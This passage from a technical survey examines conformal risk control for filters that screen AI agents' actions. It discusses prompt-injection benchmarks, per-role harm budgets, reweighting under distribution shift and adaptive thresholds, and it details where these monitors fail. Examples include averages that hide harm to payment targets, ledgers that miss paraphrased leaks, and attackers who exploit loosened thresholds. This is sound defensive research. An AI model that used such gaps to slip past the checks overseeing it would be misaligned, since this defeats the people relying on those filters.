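A filter that learns only the overall violation rate can't distinguish violations on account numbers from violations on notes. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% on targets, it would have to cut the overall budget to 0.12%, which would block more legitimate work even if nobody ever attacked a target. Feng and colleagues label each action as a whole, so their method doesn't average over an action's fields, but it still averages over kinds of action. If payments are 12% of an agent's actions and everything else is harmless, a 1% violation rate across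 all actions can again mean an 8% rate among payments.

Giving each role its own budget and threshold fixes this. The ordinary calibration rule sets each threshold using that role's fields alone. When a field scores too high, the filter restores the value from a trusted source if there is one, and otherwise withholds the field or refers it to a person.

Rahman and colleagues tested filters with overall and per-role harm budgets on recorded AgentDojo runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads during tasks such as banking and office work. With GPT-4o, a filter with a 10% overall budget let through violations in 10.5% of target fields, while the per-role filter let through none. On InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, a filter with the same overall budget had a violation rate of only 2.9% but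 let through every attacked target field.

Those comparisons favor the per-role filter because its budget for targets was only 1%. In a fairer test, several single-threshold filters had the same 1% target budget. Depending on the model and the filter, they either exceeded that budget, with violations in up to 21.2% of targets, or completed as few as 0.4% of tasks. The per-role filter's violation rate was between 0.0% and 0.3%, and it completed 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks.

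The next table gives averages over the six models on AgentDojo. The single-budget filter again has the looser 10% limit.

| Filter | Attacked runs with a high-risk field compromised | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed if the filter restores trusted values | Tasks completed if it rejects the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One overall budget | 6.0% | 16.4% | 35.0% | 27.4% |
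| One budget per role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 25.2% | 9.9% |

The protection greatly reduces task completion, especially if the filter rejects whole calls. The completion figures are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agent could not respond to the filter by trying something else.

In these benchmarks, between 85% and 94% of target fields were under attack. Attacks are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, where an average over all target fields can again hide harm in the attacked ones. If attackers reach 1% of target fields, a 1% budget for targets allows every attack to succeed. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that calibrates only on attacked fields. It limits the share of attacks that get through, however common attacks are, but it assumes that future attacks are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

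Credentials were too rare to certify separately. A 1% limit with 95% confidence requires about 300 of them, but a single calibration set held between 0 and 22, and all six models together had only about 91. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. They observed no credential violations, but the pooled guarantee is weak for credentials. The pool for GPT-4o has about 500 fields, so a 1% budget permits roughly five violations, all of which could fall on the 8 to 22 credentials.

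### Harm over a whole task

Small risks per action add up over a long task. If each action has a 1% chance of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action in 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the actions are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 1%, when the same few tasks go wrong at every step, to 50%, when no task contains more than one harmful action. Keeping the chance per task to 1% however the harms are distributed means setting a budget of 0.02% per action, which requires at least 4,999 calibration actions.

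Some harm also comes only from a combination of actions. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. Labels on single actions can miss the leak, because reading the certificate is harmless by itself and sending a note usually is too.

The basic method, CARB, calibrates on whole runs. The filter stops a run at the first action whose score is above the threshold and hands over to a person or a sandbox. A ledger defines in advance which events count as harm, and the loss is 1 if any of them occurs before the stop. Loosening the threshold never makes a run stop earlier, and recorded events stay in the ledger, so the loss is monotone and the ordinary rule applies. The expected share of runs with a recorded harm is then at most α, provided that whole runs are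 exchangeable (the actions within them need not be). A 1% budget needs at least 99 recorded runs. At 50 actions each, this is about as much data as the 0.02% budget per action needs, but the run-level budget also covers harm from actions in combination.

To compute the losses, Yu and colleagues replay each recorded run and find where each threshold would have stopped it. This works only if the filter doesn't affect the run before stopping it. Auto mode's explanations change what the agent does next, so a company using such a filter would have to collect its calibration runs with the filter in place.

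The AgentDojo tests used 984 runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. For comparison, Yu and colleagues calibrated a filter on the harmful-step rate, which counts a run's first harm and divides it by the number of actions executed. With a 5% budget, this rate was 2.7% for Qwen2.5, but 13.3% of runs ended in harm, the same as with no filter. The rate stayed low because each run contained many harmless steps. Calibrating on the ledger instead reduced the share of harmful runs to about 3.5%.

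The agents again completed far fewer tasks on their own when filtered. For Qwen3, enforcing the 5% budget stopped nearly every run. For Qwen2.5, the unfiltered agent completed 43.6% of tasks without help, compared with about 17% under a ledger-calibrated filter that scored each action using a random selection of earlier records.

The "G" in G-CARB stands for a graph that links actions sharing an identifier or copied text. The detector receives only the earlier records on a path from private data to the proposed action. On AgentDojo, this did no better than a random selection of the same size. The detector adds to its score for any earlier private record, related or not, so shortening the history by any means reduces false alarms. The graph helped in artificial tests built around near-misses, such as a run that reads private data and then sends only a public document. G-CARB stopped none of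 the harmless runs, while the detector stopped a third of them when given the full history and two thirds when given random records. All the calibrated filters stopped every leak.

The guarantee covers only harm that the ledger defines. The AgentDojo ledger records a leak of private data only when planted marker text is copied exactly, so an agent could leak a paraphrased secret without it counting as a loss.

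### Several layers of review

Many filters, including auto mode and CORA, have more than one layer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, work out how to divide a budget among layers. In their systems, a cheap language model answers a question if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive model.

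Each question is accepted by at most one model, so the layers' errors add up exactly to the total, provided that every layer's errors are measured as a share of all questions. If one layer accepts 10 questions out of 100 and gets 2 wrong, its selective risk is 20%, but it contributes 2% to the total. The operator gives each layer a budget α*ₖ*, with the budgets summing to α, and tests it on separate data. If layer *k* wrongly accepts *m*ₖ of its *n*ₖ test questions, it passes when

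$$\frac{m_k + 1}{n_k + 1} \le \alpha_k.$$

The cascade goes live only if every layer passes.

A payment company could use the same accounting to give its detector a harm budget of 0.7% and the reviewer of blocked payments 0.3%. A separate budget would have exposed the problem with CORA's reviewer, which apparently added more harm (3.25 percentage points) than the detector let through (2.42). But each layer needs enough test cases for its own share, and a 0.3% budget requires at least 333.

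When no model in the cascade is confident enough, the system still returns its most confident answer, and errors in that answer don't count towards the budget. An action filter that copied this design would run actions it was meant to block and leave any harm they caused out of the budget. The main experiments also use a 45% budget, which is far too loose for payments. On one benchmark, the layered method accepted wrong answers to 16.67% of questions, compared with 18% under a single overall budget, a difference of 4 questions in 300.

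### The least that any filter must block

Some budgets are out of reach without heavy blocking, whatever the method. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum in terms of the base risk μ, which is the average loss if everything runs, and the largest possible loss *M*. Let *p* be the share of actions that run. If the selective risk is at most α, those actions contribute at most α*p* to the base risk. The blocked ones would have contributed at most *M* each, so

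$$\mu \le \alpha p + M(1-p), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

If 5% of proposed payments are harmful, α is 1% and *M* is 1, the company must block at least 0.04/0.99, or 4.04%, of payments. For a budget on the average loss, the same reasoning gives a minimum of (μ − α)/*M*, or 4%. The argument uses no calibration data, so it also applies to a Bayesian filter that must keep harm within the same limit.

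Only a detector that ranks the harmful payments above all the others reaches this minimum. With the noise detector from the start of this section, the company would have to block 80% of payments to meet the average budget. It would have to block every payment to meet the selective budget, since 5% of any payments it allowed would be harmful. The minimum is higher when losses are smaller and more spread out, because each blocked action then removes less harm. If no loss could exceed 0.5 and the base risk stayed at 5%, the minimum would be 8.2%.

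Kotte applied the formula to language models that extract information, answer questions and classify text. With a 10% limit, a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in news text has to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, because its base risk is 24%. A 3-billion-parameter model with a base risk of 42% has to withhold at least 35.6%. An operator can estimate the base risk from a labelled sample before calibration. If the minimum is more than the operator's reviewers can handle, a better detector won't help, and the operator needs a safer agent or a larger harm budget.

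## Reweighting calibration data when deployment differs

Suppose a company calibrates its filter on 1,000 labelled actions by an office agent, of which 100 are payments and the rest are emails, calendar entries and the like. It then moves the agent to the accounts department, where half of all actions are payments. Past and future actions are no longer exchangeable, and the ordinary rule can fail badly. If the company sets a 1% limit on the chance that an action is harmful and passes the filter, the rule lets 9 harmful calibration actions pass. If only payments do harm, all 9 are payments, and a new payment has a 10 in 101 chance of being harmful and passing. Since half of the new actions are payments, the chance for a new action overall is about 5%.

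The calibration set does contain evidence about payments, just in the wrong proportion. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportion by giving each calibration case a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability (or density) of case *x* during calibration and *q*(*x*) is its probability in deployment. The case *x* is whatever the company records before the outcome, meaning the situation and the proposed action. If only the share of payments has changed, a payment gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and any other action gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

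That paper concerns prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues carried the idea over to risk control, though without an experiment, as Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*. For the payment filter, the weighted rule takes the largest τ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,L_i(\tau) + w(x_{n+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{n+1})} \le \alpha.$$

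The last term in the numerator is again the worst-case loss on the new action, now multiplied by that action's weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule.

In the example, the calibration weights add up to 1,000. When the agent proposes a payment, the weights of the harmful calibration actions that pass, plus a reserve of 5 for the new payment, may total at most 1% of 1,005. That leaves 5.05, which is enough for one harmful payment and no other harmful action. This brings the expected harm back to 1%. When the agent proposes an email, the reserve is 0.56, so one harmful payment and eight other harmful actions can pass. The threshold therefore depends on what the agent proposes. A company that wants a single threshold can use the largest possible weight as the reserve for every new action, which is always at least as strict as setting the threshold for each action.

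### Weighted exchangeability

The proof for the ordinary rule supposed that we know the collection of cases but not their order, and used the fact that each case was equally likely to be the new one. Here some cases are likelier than others. Consider the arrangement in which case *i* is the new one. Its probability contains *q*(*x*ᵢ) for that case and *p*(*x*ⱼ) for each of the others, which is the same as the product of all the *p*'s times *w*(*x*ᵢ). The product of the *p*'s is the same whichever case is new, and so are the chances of the outcomes given the cases. Only the weight differs, so

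$$P(\text{case } i \text{ is the new one} \mid \text{the collection}) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)}.$$

If the new action in the example is a payment, each of the 101 payments has a 5 in 1,005 chance of being the new one, and each of the other actions has a 0.56 in 1,005 chance.

The rest of the argument is the same as before. Let τ′ be the largest threshold for which the weighted average loss over all *n* + 1 cases is at most α. This threshold depends only on the collection, and the expected loss on the new case at τ′ equals that weighted average. The usable threshold is never higher than τ′, for the same reason as before.

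Tibshirani and colleagues call cases weighted exchangeable if their joint density is the product of one weight function per case and a factor that doesn't depend on their order. Independent cases from different distributions satisfy this if the distributions overlap, and so do some dependent cases. The weighted rule can leave more of the risk budget unused than the ordinary rule, because a single calibration case may carry a large weight and make the estimated risk jump from far below the budget to above it.

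### The effective sample size

Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In the example this is 1,000²/2,778 = 360. The average guarantee still holds, but the true harm rate varies from one calibration set to the next about as much as it would with 360 unweighted cases.

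Tibshirani and colleagues checked this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a model to a quarter of the data, calibrated prediction intervals with 90% target coverage on another quarter, and resampled the rest to build a shifted test set. They repeated this 5,000 times. The intervals covered 90.2% of cases without a shift but only 82.2% with it, so the error rate nearly doubled. Weighting with the true ratio restored coverage to 90.8%. The weighted method's coverage varied more between trials than coverage had without a shift, but almost exactly as much as the unweighted method's did with only *n̂* calibration cases.

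A larger shift can make the certificate useless. If only 10 of the 1,000 calibration actions had been payments, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. The reserve for a new payment would be 50 out of 1,050, or 4.8%. This exceeds a 1% budget, so the filter would block every payment, even if no calibration payment had done harm.

If only the mix of a few known kinds of action changes, the company can also calibrate each kind separately, as with the per-role budgets above. With 100 calibration payments and a 1% budget, none of the harmful ones may pass the filter, which is slightly stricter than the weighted rule. But the 1% limit then holds for payments on their own, whatever the mix becomes.

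### How an agent can break the premises

The weighted proof assumes that the company knows the ratio *w*(*x*), that every deployment case could have occurred during calibration, and that the chance of harm in a given case is the same in deployment as in calibration.

In practice the company has to estimate the ratio, which requires deployment cases but not their harm labels. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell calibration cases from deployment cases. If it gives case *x* a probability *p̂* of coming from deployment, the weight is *p̂*/(1 − *p̂*), up to a constant that cancels in the rule. These weights gave 91.0% coverage on the wing data with either of two kinds of classifier. But each of those cases consisted of five numbers, and a reliable ratio is much harder to estimate for an agent's case, which may consist of a screenshot, a long history and a free-form command.

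Errors in the ratio make the certificate inaccurate. If the company believes that payments will make up 30% of actions when the true figure is 50%, it gives them a weight of 3, and the rule lets two harmful calibration payments pass instead of one. Expected harm is then about 1.5%. More generally, if the weights come from separate data, harm exceeds the budget by at most the total variation distance between the deployment distribution the weights imply and the real one. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 20 percentage points, so the bound is far too loose to help with a 1% budget.

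Assuming that the shift acts through a simple variable makes the weights easier to estimate. If only the frequency of each app changes, and the actions within each app stay as they were, the ratio of app frequencies is the correct weight. Feng and colleagues use this ratio in CORA, their filter for phone agents. They divide the foreground app's share of a recent window of unlabelled deployment data by its share of the calibration set. They then clip the result, raising it to a fixed minimum or lowering it to a fixed maximum if it falls outside that range.

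CORA's weighted rule uses the maximum weight for every new action, so one threshold applies to all of them. Clipping the weights stops a rare app from dominating the calculation, but it also gives too little weight to the apps whose use has grown most. In the payment example, clipping at 2 would treat payments as 29% of actions instead of 50%, and harm would again be about 1.5%. An upper clip can therefore make the filter less cautious, although Feng and colleagues call weighted calibration a conservative extension.

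An app that the user installed after calibration has a calibration frequency of zero, so its weight is infinite. The weighted rule then blocks every action in that app, which is sensible because the calibration set has no evidence about it. With a clipped weight, the filter allows some of those actions based on evidence from other apps. If the new app accounts for 20% of actions, and a tenth of those are harmful and pass the filter, those alone make up 2% of all actions. Tibshirani and colleagues had the same problem with the wing data. One of their classifiers sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case came from deployment, which made the weight infinite, so they also had to clip.

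The chance of harm can also change while every case looks the same as before. Suppose an app update makes the "Continue" button on a payment screen send the money instead of opening a summary. The agent sees the same screens and taps the same buttons as often as before, so every weight is 1, the threshold stays where it was, and unlabelled data can't reveal the problem, however much is collected.

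Which premise fails can depend on how the company describes a case. Suppose the fraudsters start sending invoices in the name of a new supplier. If *x* includes the supplier's name, the company can see without any labels that the new invoices are unlike anything in the calibration set. With only the amount and the date in *x*, the new invoices look like earlier ones but are more dangerous. A fuller description thus lets the company detect some failures it would otherwise miss, but it also makes the weights more extreme and the effective sample smaller.

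Weights can correct one simple change in the chance of harm. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same likelihood-ratio weights to label shift, in which outcomes become more or less frequent but the cases with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose 2% of calibration actions were harmful and 4% of deployment actions are. Harmful actions get a weight of 2 and harmless ones a weight of 0.98. With 1,000 calibration actions, the number of harmful ones allowed to pass falls from 9 to 4. The company has to know the new share of harmful actions, and the method fails if the new harmful actions have lower scores than the old ones.

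### Fixed weights when nobody knows the ratio

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask for much less knowledge and give a weaker guarantee. The company chooses weights between 0 and 1 in advance, usually with larger weights on recent cases, and a theorem limits how much coverage a shift of any kind can cost. Farinhas and colleagues extend this to risk control. Their rule takes the largest τ for which

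$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i(\tau) + 1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + 1} \le \alpha,$$

and for losses between 0 and 1 the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\tau)] \le \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i).$$

*Z* is the whole sequence of cases, *Z*ⁱ is the same sequence with case *i* and the new case swapped, and *d*_TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of *Z* and *Z*ⁱ. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so the penalty is zero.

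The penalty comes from swapping the new case with calibration case *i*, so that the new case counts as a calibration case. The swap changes the expectation of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most the total variation distance. Averaging over the positions in proportion to their weights bounds the expected loss on the new case by a weighted average of losses, which the rule keeps within α, plus a weighted average of the distances. No weight may exceed 1, because the threshold is conservative only if no calibration case outweighs the new one.

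Suppose fraud patterns changed 200 payments ago in a record of 1,000 independent payments, and the old and new distributions differ by 5 percentage points in total variation. Because the payments are independent, swapping an old payment with the one being tested changes the joint distribution by at most twice that, or 10 points. With equal weights, old payments hold 80% of the weight, so the change can add up to 8 points to the 1% error rate allowed. If each payment instead counts 1% less than the one after it (a weight of 0.99 to the power of its age), old payments hold 13% of the weight and the change adds at most 1.3 points.

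But those weights add up to less than 99 however long the record is, so the reserve of 1 takes up slightly more than 1% of the total and the filter would block everything. The weights would have to fall more slowly, which brings back some of the penalty. A company that knows when the change happened does better to discard the older payments. With the remaining 200, the filter can let one harmful payment through under a 1% budget, without any penalty.

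Farinhas and colleagues tested weights of this kind, with the same 0.99 decay, on simulated data in which a model assigned up to 10 labels to each case. They aimed to miss at most 20% of the true labels on average.

| Simulated data | Missed labels, ordinary rule | Missed labels, recent cases weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two abrupt changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| Gradual drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

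The weighted rule met the target in all three settings, although the theorem would have allowed it to exceed 20% in the last two. On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, it kept the average loss close to a 5% limit during a noisy period when the ordinary rule exceeded that limit.

For a system that answers questions from Wikipedia, Farinhas and colleagues also tried giving more weight to calibration questions similar in meaning to the new one. The weighted and unweighted rules both met a 30% limit on the loss, but the weighted rule did so with an average of 23.0 candidate answers instead of 24.6. An action filter could likewise give more weight to past actions that resemble the proposed one. The theorem covers such weights only in a modified form, with distances that account for how the weights depend on the data.

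Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, fixed weights give some protection even when the meaning of a screen changes. But the company doesn't know the distances, so it can report that harm is at most 1% plus a penalty, but usually not how large the penalty is.

### When the agent itself changes

Sometimes the shift occurs because the company replaces the model behind the agent. An agent's policy π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that it proposes action *a* in situation *x*. If the distribution of situations stays the same, the probability of the situation cancels, and the weight for a calibration action is π₁(*a* | *x*)/π₀(*a* | *x*), where π₀ is the old policy and π₁ the new one. A company that can compute both probabilities knows this weight exactly, so it could use labeled actions from the old model to recalibrate its filter before deploying the new model.

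Reweighting works best for single decisions. Over a whole task, the agent's early actions affect which situations it meets later, so the weight for a run has to be the product of the ratios at every step. If the new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 steps, the run has a weight of about 9,100, and a few such runs would dominate the calibration set.

Reweighting is also harder if the new model learned from the calibration cases, because the ordinary covariate-shift proof assumes the deployment distribution was fixed beforehand. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) also covers feedback covariate shift, in which that distribution depends on the data already drawn. The argument from an unordered collection still works, but each ordering of the cases now implies a different training history and so a different final policy. The weight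 of case *i* is the share of the total probability that comes from orderings that end in *i*. Ten cases have about 3.6 million orderings, so exact weights are usually impractical to compute.

Those methods evaluate a policy that somebody has already chosen. If a developer estimates the risk of fifty candidates and picks the most capable one that appears safe, the winner may well be one whose estimate came out too low by luck. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice part of the calibration. They start with a safe policy π₀ whose risk is within the budget and an improved but untested policy π₁, and combine the two with a cap *c*:

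$$\pi_c(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_1(a \mid x),\; c\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

A very small cap gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose both agents handle invoices from suppliers whose bank details have changed. The old agent pays at once in 1% of cases and otherwise asks for confirmation, which is harmless. The new agent pays at once in 20% of cases. With a cap of 4, the formula weights paying at once against asking in the ratio 4 to 80, so the combined agent pays at once in 4.8% of cases.

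To carry this out, the system draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability *c*π₀/π₁, or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws another. In the example, it accepts one in five proposed immediate payments. This procedure filters actions without a detector, since it rejects an action only because the action is much less likely under the old policy than under the new one.

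The method chooses the cap as follows. It goes through a list of caps in ascending order. For each one, it weights the recorded cases by how much likelier the combined policy makes them, adds a worst-case loss with the largest weight a new action could have, and checks whether the weighted average loss is within the budget. It stops at the first failure and uses the last cap that passed. The order matters because the estimated risk may rise and fall as the cap grows. If the old agent's record holds 1,000 cases, including 10 immediate payments of which one was harmful, the calculation goes like this:

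| Cap | Share of cases paid at once | Weighted harm estimate, with reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.72% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 1.17% |
| None | 20% | 3.92% |

Under a 1% budget, the method selects a cap of 4. Even if no harm had been recorded, the reserve would prevent the agent from making any action more than about ten times as likely as before. Larger changes would need more data from the old policy, or several rounds in which the agent collects new data under each combined policy.

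The theorem bounds the expected loss by

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where *B* is the largest possible loss and ε limits the expected relative change in the selected cap when one case takes another's place in the calibration data. With a small budget this extra term can be large. For yes/no harm and a 1% budget, an average change of 10% in the cap gives a bound of about 11%. In the example, a second harmful payment in the record would cut the cap from 4 to 2, so the theorem would promise very little.

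Besides a safe starting policy, the guarantee requires that situations stay stable and that all policies allow the same actions, even if some have tiny probabilities. Mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one helps meet the requirement about actions. The guarantee also assumes exact weights. Prinster and colleagues replace these with estimates that treat all earlier policies as one mixture, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the algorithm they ran. Someone also has to compute the probability of each action, which is difficult for an agent that reasons at length before it acts, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same action. A company that rents its model may not see the probabilities at all.

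None of their experiments involved everyday agent work. In one, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some choices counted as violations. On three datasets, the method kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases further than without the cap. In another, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a simulated version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of sequences came to be invalid. Budgets above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In a third experiment, on a standard optimization problem with a 40% budget, violations stayed well below the limit in all three settings, while the uncontrolled method far exceeded it.

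A violation in these experiments wastes one trial, so such large budgets are reasonable. A payment agent needs a budget perhaps forty times smaller, and at that level the reserve for the new action and the instability term matter much more.

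## Moving the threshold after each outcome with adaptive conformal inference

Weighting corrects for a shift that the company can describe in advance. When fraudsters change their methods without warning, the company may find out only when harmful payments start getting through. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduces a method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), that tightens the threshold after each error and relaxes it a little after each success.

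They designed it for prediction sets, but it carries over to a filter. The filter keeps a working budget αₜ and sets the threshold for payment *t* with the ordinary calibration rule, using αₜ in place of α. When the outcome is known, the company updates the working budget:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - L_t).$$

Here *L*ₜ is the loss on payment *t*, as before, and the target α stays fixed. Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005. With that step size and a target of 1%, a harmful payment lowers the working budget by 0.495 percentage points and any other outcome raises it by 0.005 points, so it takes 99 harmless outcomes to offset one harmful payment.

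Suppose the working budget starts at 1%. One harmful payment lowers it to 0.505%, and a second lowers it to 0.01%. With 999 calibration payments, the calibration rule blocks everything when the budget is below 0.1%, so the filter blocks every payment after two harmful ones in a row. Blocked payments count as harmless, so the working budget then rises slowly, and the filter can allow payments again after blocking 18.

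### Why the average holds

Adding up the updates from the first payment to payment *T* gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - L_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t = \alpha T + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Harm can therefore exceed the target by a lot only if the working budget falls far below its starting point. It can't. Once the working budget is below zero, the filter blocks everything, nothing does harm, and the budget rises. It can fall only from zero or above, and by less than γ at a time, so it never drops below −γ. This gives

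$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t \le \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

In the example, the last term is 3/*T*, so the number of harmful payments is never more than 3 above 1% of all payments so far.

This argument assumes nothing about the payments or the detector. It holds even if the payments come from a fraudster who knows the threshold and the detector is useless. But the company must learn the outcome of each executed payment before it decides on the next. If it discovers fraud only 500 payments later, hundreds more harmful payments may run before the first correction.

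A bound that holds for every sequence of payments also holds when the next payment is certain to be fraudulent, so it guarantees nothing about that payment. It also doesn't control the selective risk or the loss within particular groups of payments, because it limits only the average loss.

### How much harm can arrive at once

Gibbs and Candès state their bound for deviations in both directions. The average error differs from the target by at most

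$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T},$$

which is 199/*T* in the example. The average is thus certain to be within one percentage point of the target only after 19,900 steps. Most of that 199 allows for too few errors, which a payment company won't mind. The limit on excess harm since launch is 3, so the harm rate is at most 2% after 300 payments.

But we get a number close to 199 again if we start counting later. Suppose the first 19,800 payments do no harm, so the working budget climbs to 100%. A fraudster then submits invoices that score lower than any harmful payment in the calibration set, and about 200 of them go through in a row before the filter starts blocking them. The average since launch is then about 1%, and the guarantee still holds.

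This can be worse for a filter than for a prediction set. When the working level in the original method goes above 100%, the prediction set is empty, which is always an error, so the level falls again. But a filter that lets every payment run may cause no harm, so its working budget can keep growing. After 100,000 harmless payments, the budget would be 501%, enough to let about 1,000 harmful payments run in a row.

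The company can prevent this by capping the working budget. If 40 of the 999 calibration payments are harmful, every payment runs once the working budget reaches 4.1%, so a cap at that level blocks no extra payments while the budget is at the cap. The bound since launch still holds, because the cap only lowers the working budget. With the cap, starting the same sum at any later payment shows that harm in any stretch exceeds 1% of the payments in it by at most about 9 payments.

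Nine extra duplicate invoices may be tolerable if the suppliers refund them. But the loss may be permanent if a thief has already withdrawn the money or an agent has deleted a database that has no backup. ACI responds only after the harm, and the deleted data stays lost even if 99 harmless actions afterwards restore the average. Even one more such error than the target allows may be too many, so it would be safer to send all actions of this kind to a person and use ACI for the rest.

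### Choosing the step size

The next table shows what the step size does to the payment filter, starting from a working budget of 1%.

| Step size γ | Limit on excess harmful payments since launch | Harmful payments in a row that close the filter | Harmless outcomes in a row after which everything runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 21 | 19 | 6,200 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 2 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1 | 62 |

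Larger steps give a stronger guarantee and a more erratic filter. With very small steps, ACI behaves almost like a fixed threshold.

Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still following the shifts in their data. They were predicting the volatility of stock prices with a 10% error target, so one error lowered the level by less than a twentieth of that target. In a filter with a 1% error budget, the same step would lower the level by about half the budget. They show results for four stocks, chosen from twelve because a fixed method had clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method's intervals missed far too often during the 2008 crisis. ACI's error rate, averaged over two-year windows, varied no more than it would by chance, and ACI also did well on the other eight stocks.

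The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which nobody knows beforehand. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and favour those that have done well recently. This lets the method adjust faster after an abrupt change. It compares how each copy would have handled the same case, so a filter would also need to know whether the payments it blocked were harmful.

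### Meeting the average without a detector

A rule can ignore the risk scores and still give a better guarantee than ACI. It lets every payment run as long as the harmful payments it has let through make up at most 1% of all payments so far, and otherwise blocks everything. Whatever the fraudsters do, the number of harmful payments let through never exceeds 1% of the total by more than one, compared with three for ACI. Yet the payments it lets run are no safer than they would be without a filter, as with the noise detector described earlier.

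So a filter can meet the long-run average by alternating between two bad settings. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge a similar objection from Bastani and colleagues, that ACI may reach its target by compensating for past mistakes, with periods of too much caution offsetting periods of too little. Gibbs and Candès report evidence that their newer method does not behave this way.

For ACI with a constant step size, the swings are unavoidable. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that even in the easiest case, with independent data from one unchanging distribution and a fixed scoring model, the prediction set will contain every possible answer infinitely often and will be empty infinitely often. In the payment filter, two harmful payments close together are enough to block everything, and 620 harmless outcomes in a row are enough to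 let everything run. Both will keep happening by chance if the filter runs for long enough.

Their remedy is to shrink the steps over time. They also move the threshold itself instead of a working budget, which for a filter gives

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta_t(\alpha - L_t),$$

where the step size ηₜ might be proportional to *t*^−0.6. On independent data from one distribution, the threshold then converges to the one with the target error rate, provided that only one threshold has it. The filter settles down, and the error rate approaches the target at each step as well as on average.

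Shrinking the steps weakens the worst-case guarantee, because the threshold reacts more slowly to later outcomes. For scores between 0 and 1 and a threshold capped at 1, excess harm is at most (1 + η₁)/η_T. With a first step of 0.05, this bound allows more than 5,000 excess harmful payments among the first 10,000, and it guarantees an excess below one percentage point only after about 200 million payments. By payment 10,000 the steps are 251 times smaller than the first, so a new kind of fraud would have to succeed hundreds of times to move the threshold as far as one early success did.

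Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also cover step sizes that increase again. A company could return to large steps whenever it suspects a shift, and the average would still converge to the target if resets are rare and the steps don't shrink too fast.

### Settings that are eventually safe

The proof for the payment filter relied on one assumption about the world, that blocking everything stops the harm at once. This fails in the earlier example of an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) replaces the assumption with a weaker one. Its method uses the same update as ACI to adjust a control variable λ, which makes an agent's decisions more or less cautious. The weaker assumption is that the family of decisions is *eventually safe*, meaning that there is a cautious setting λ_safe and a number of steps *K* such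 that, for every possible sequence of events, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for *K* steps, the average loss over those steps is within the target.

If λ starts no more than one step below λ_safe, the average loss after *T* ≥ *K* steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\gamma + K}{T}.$$

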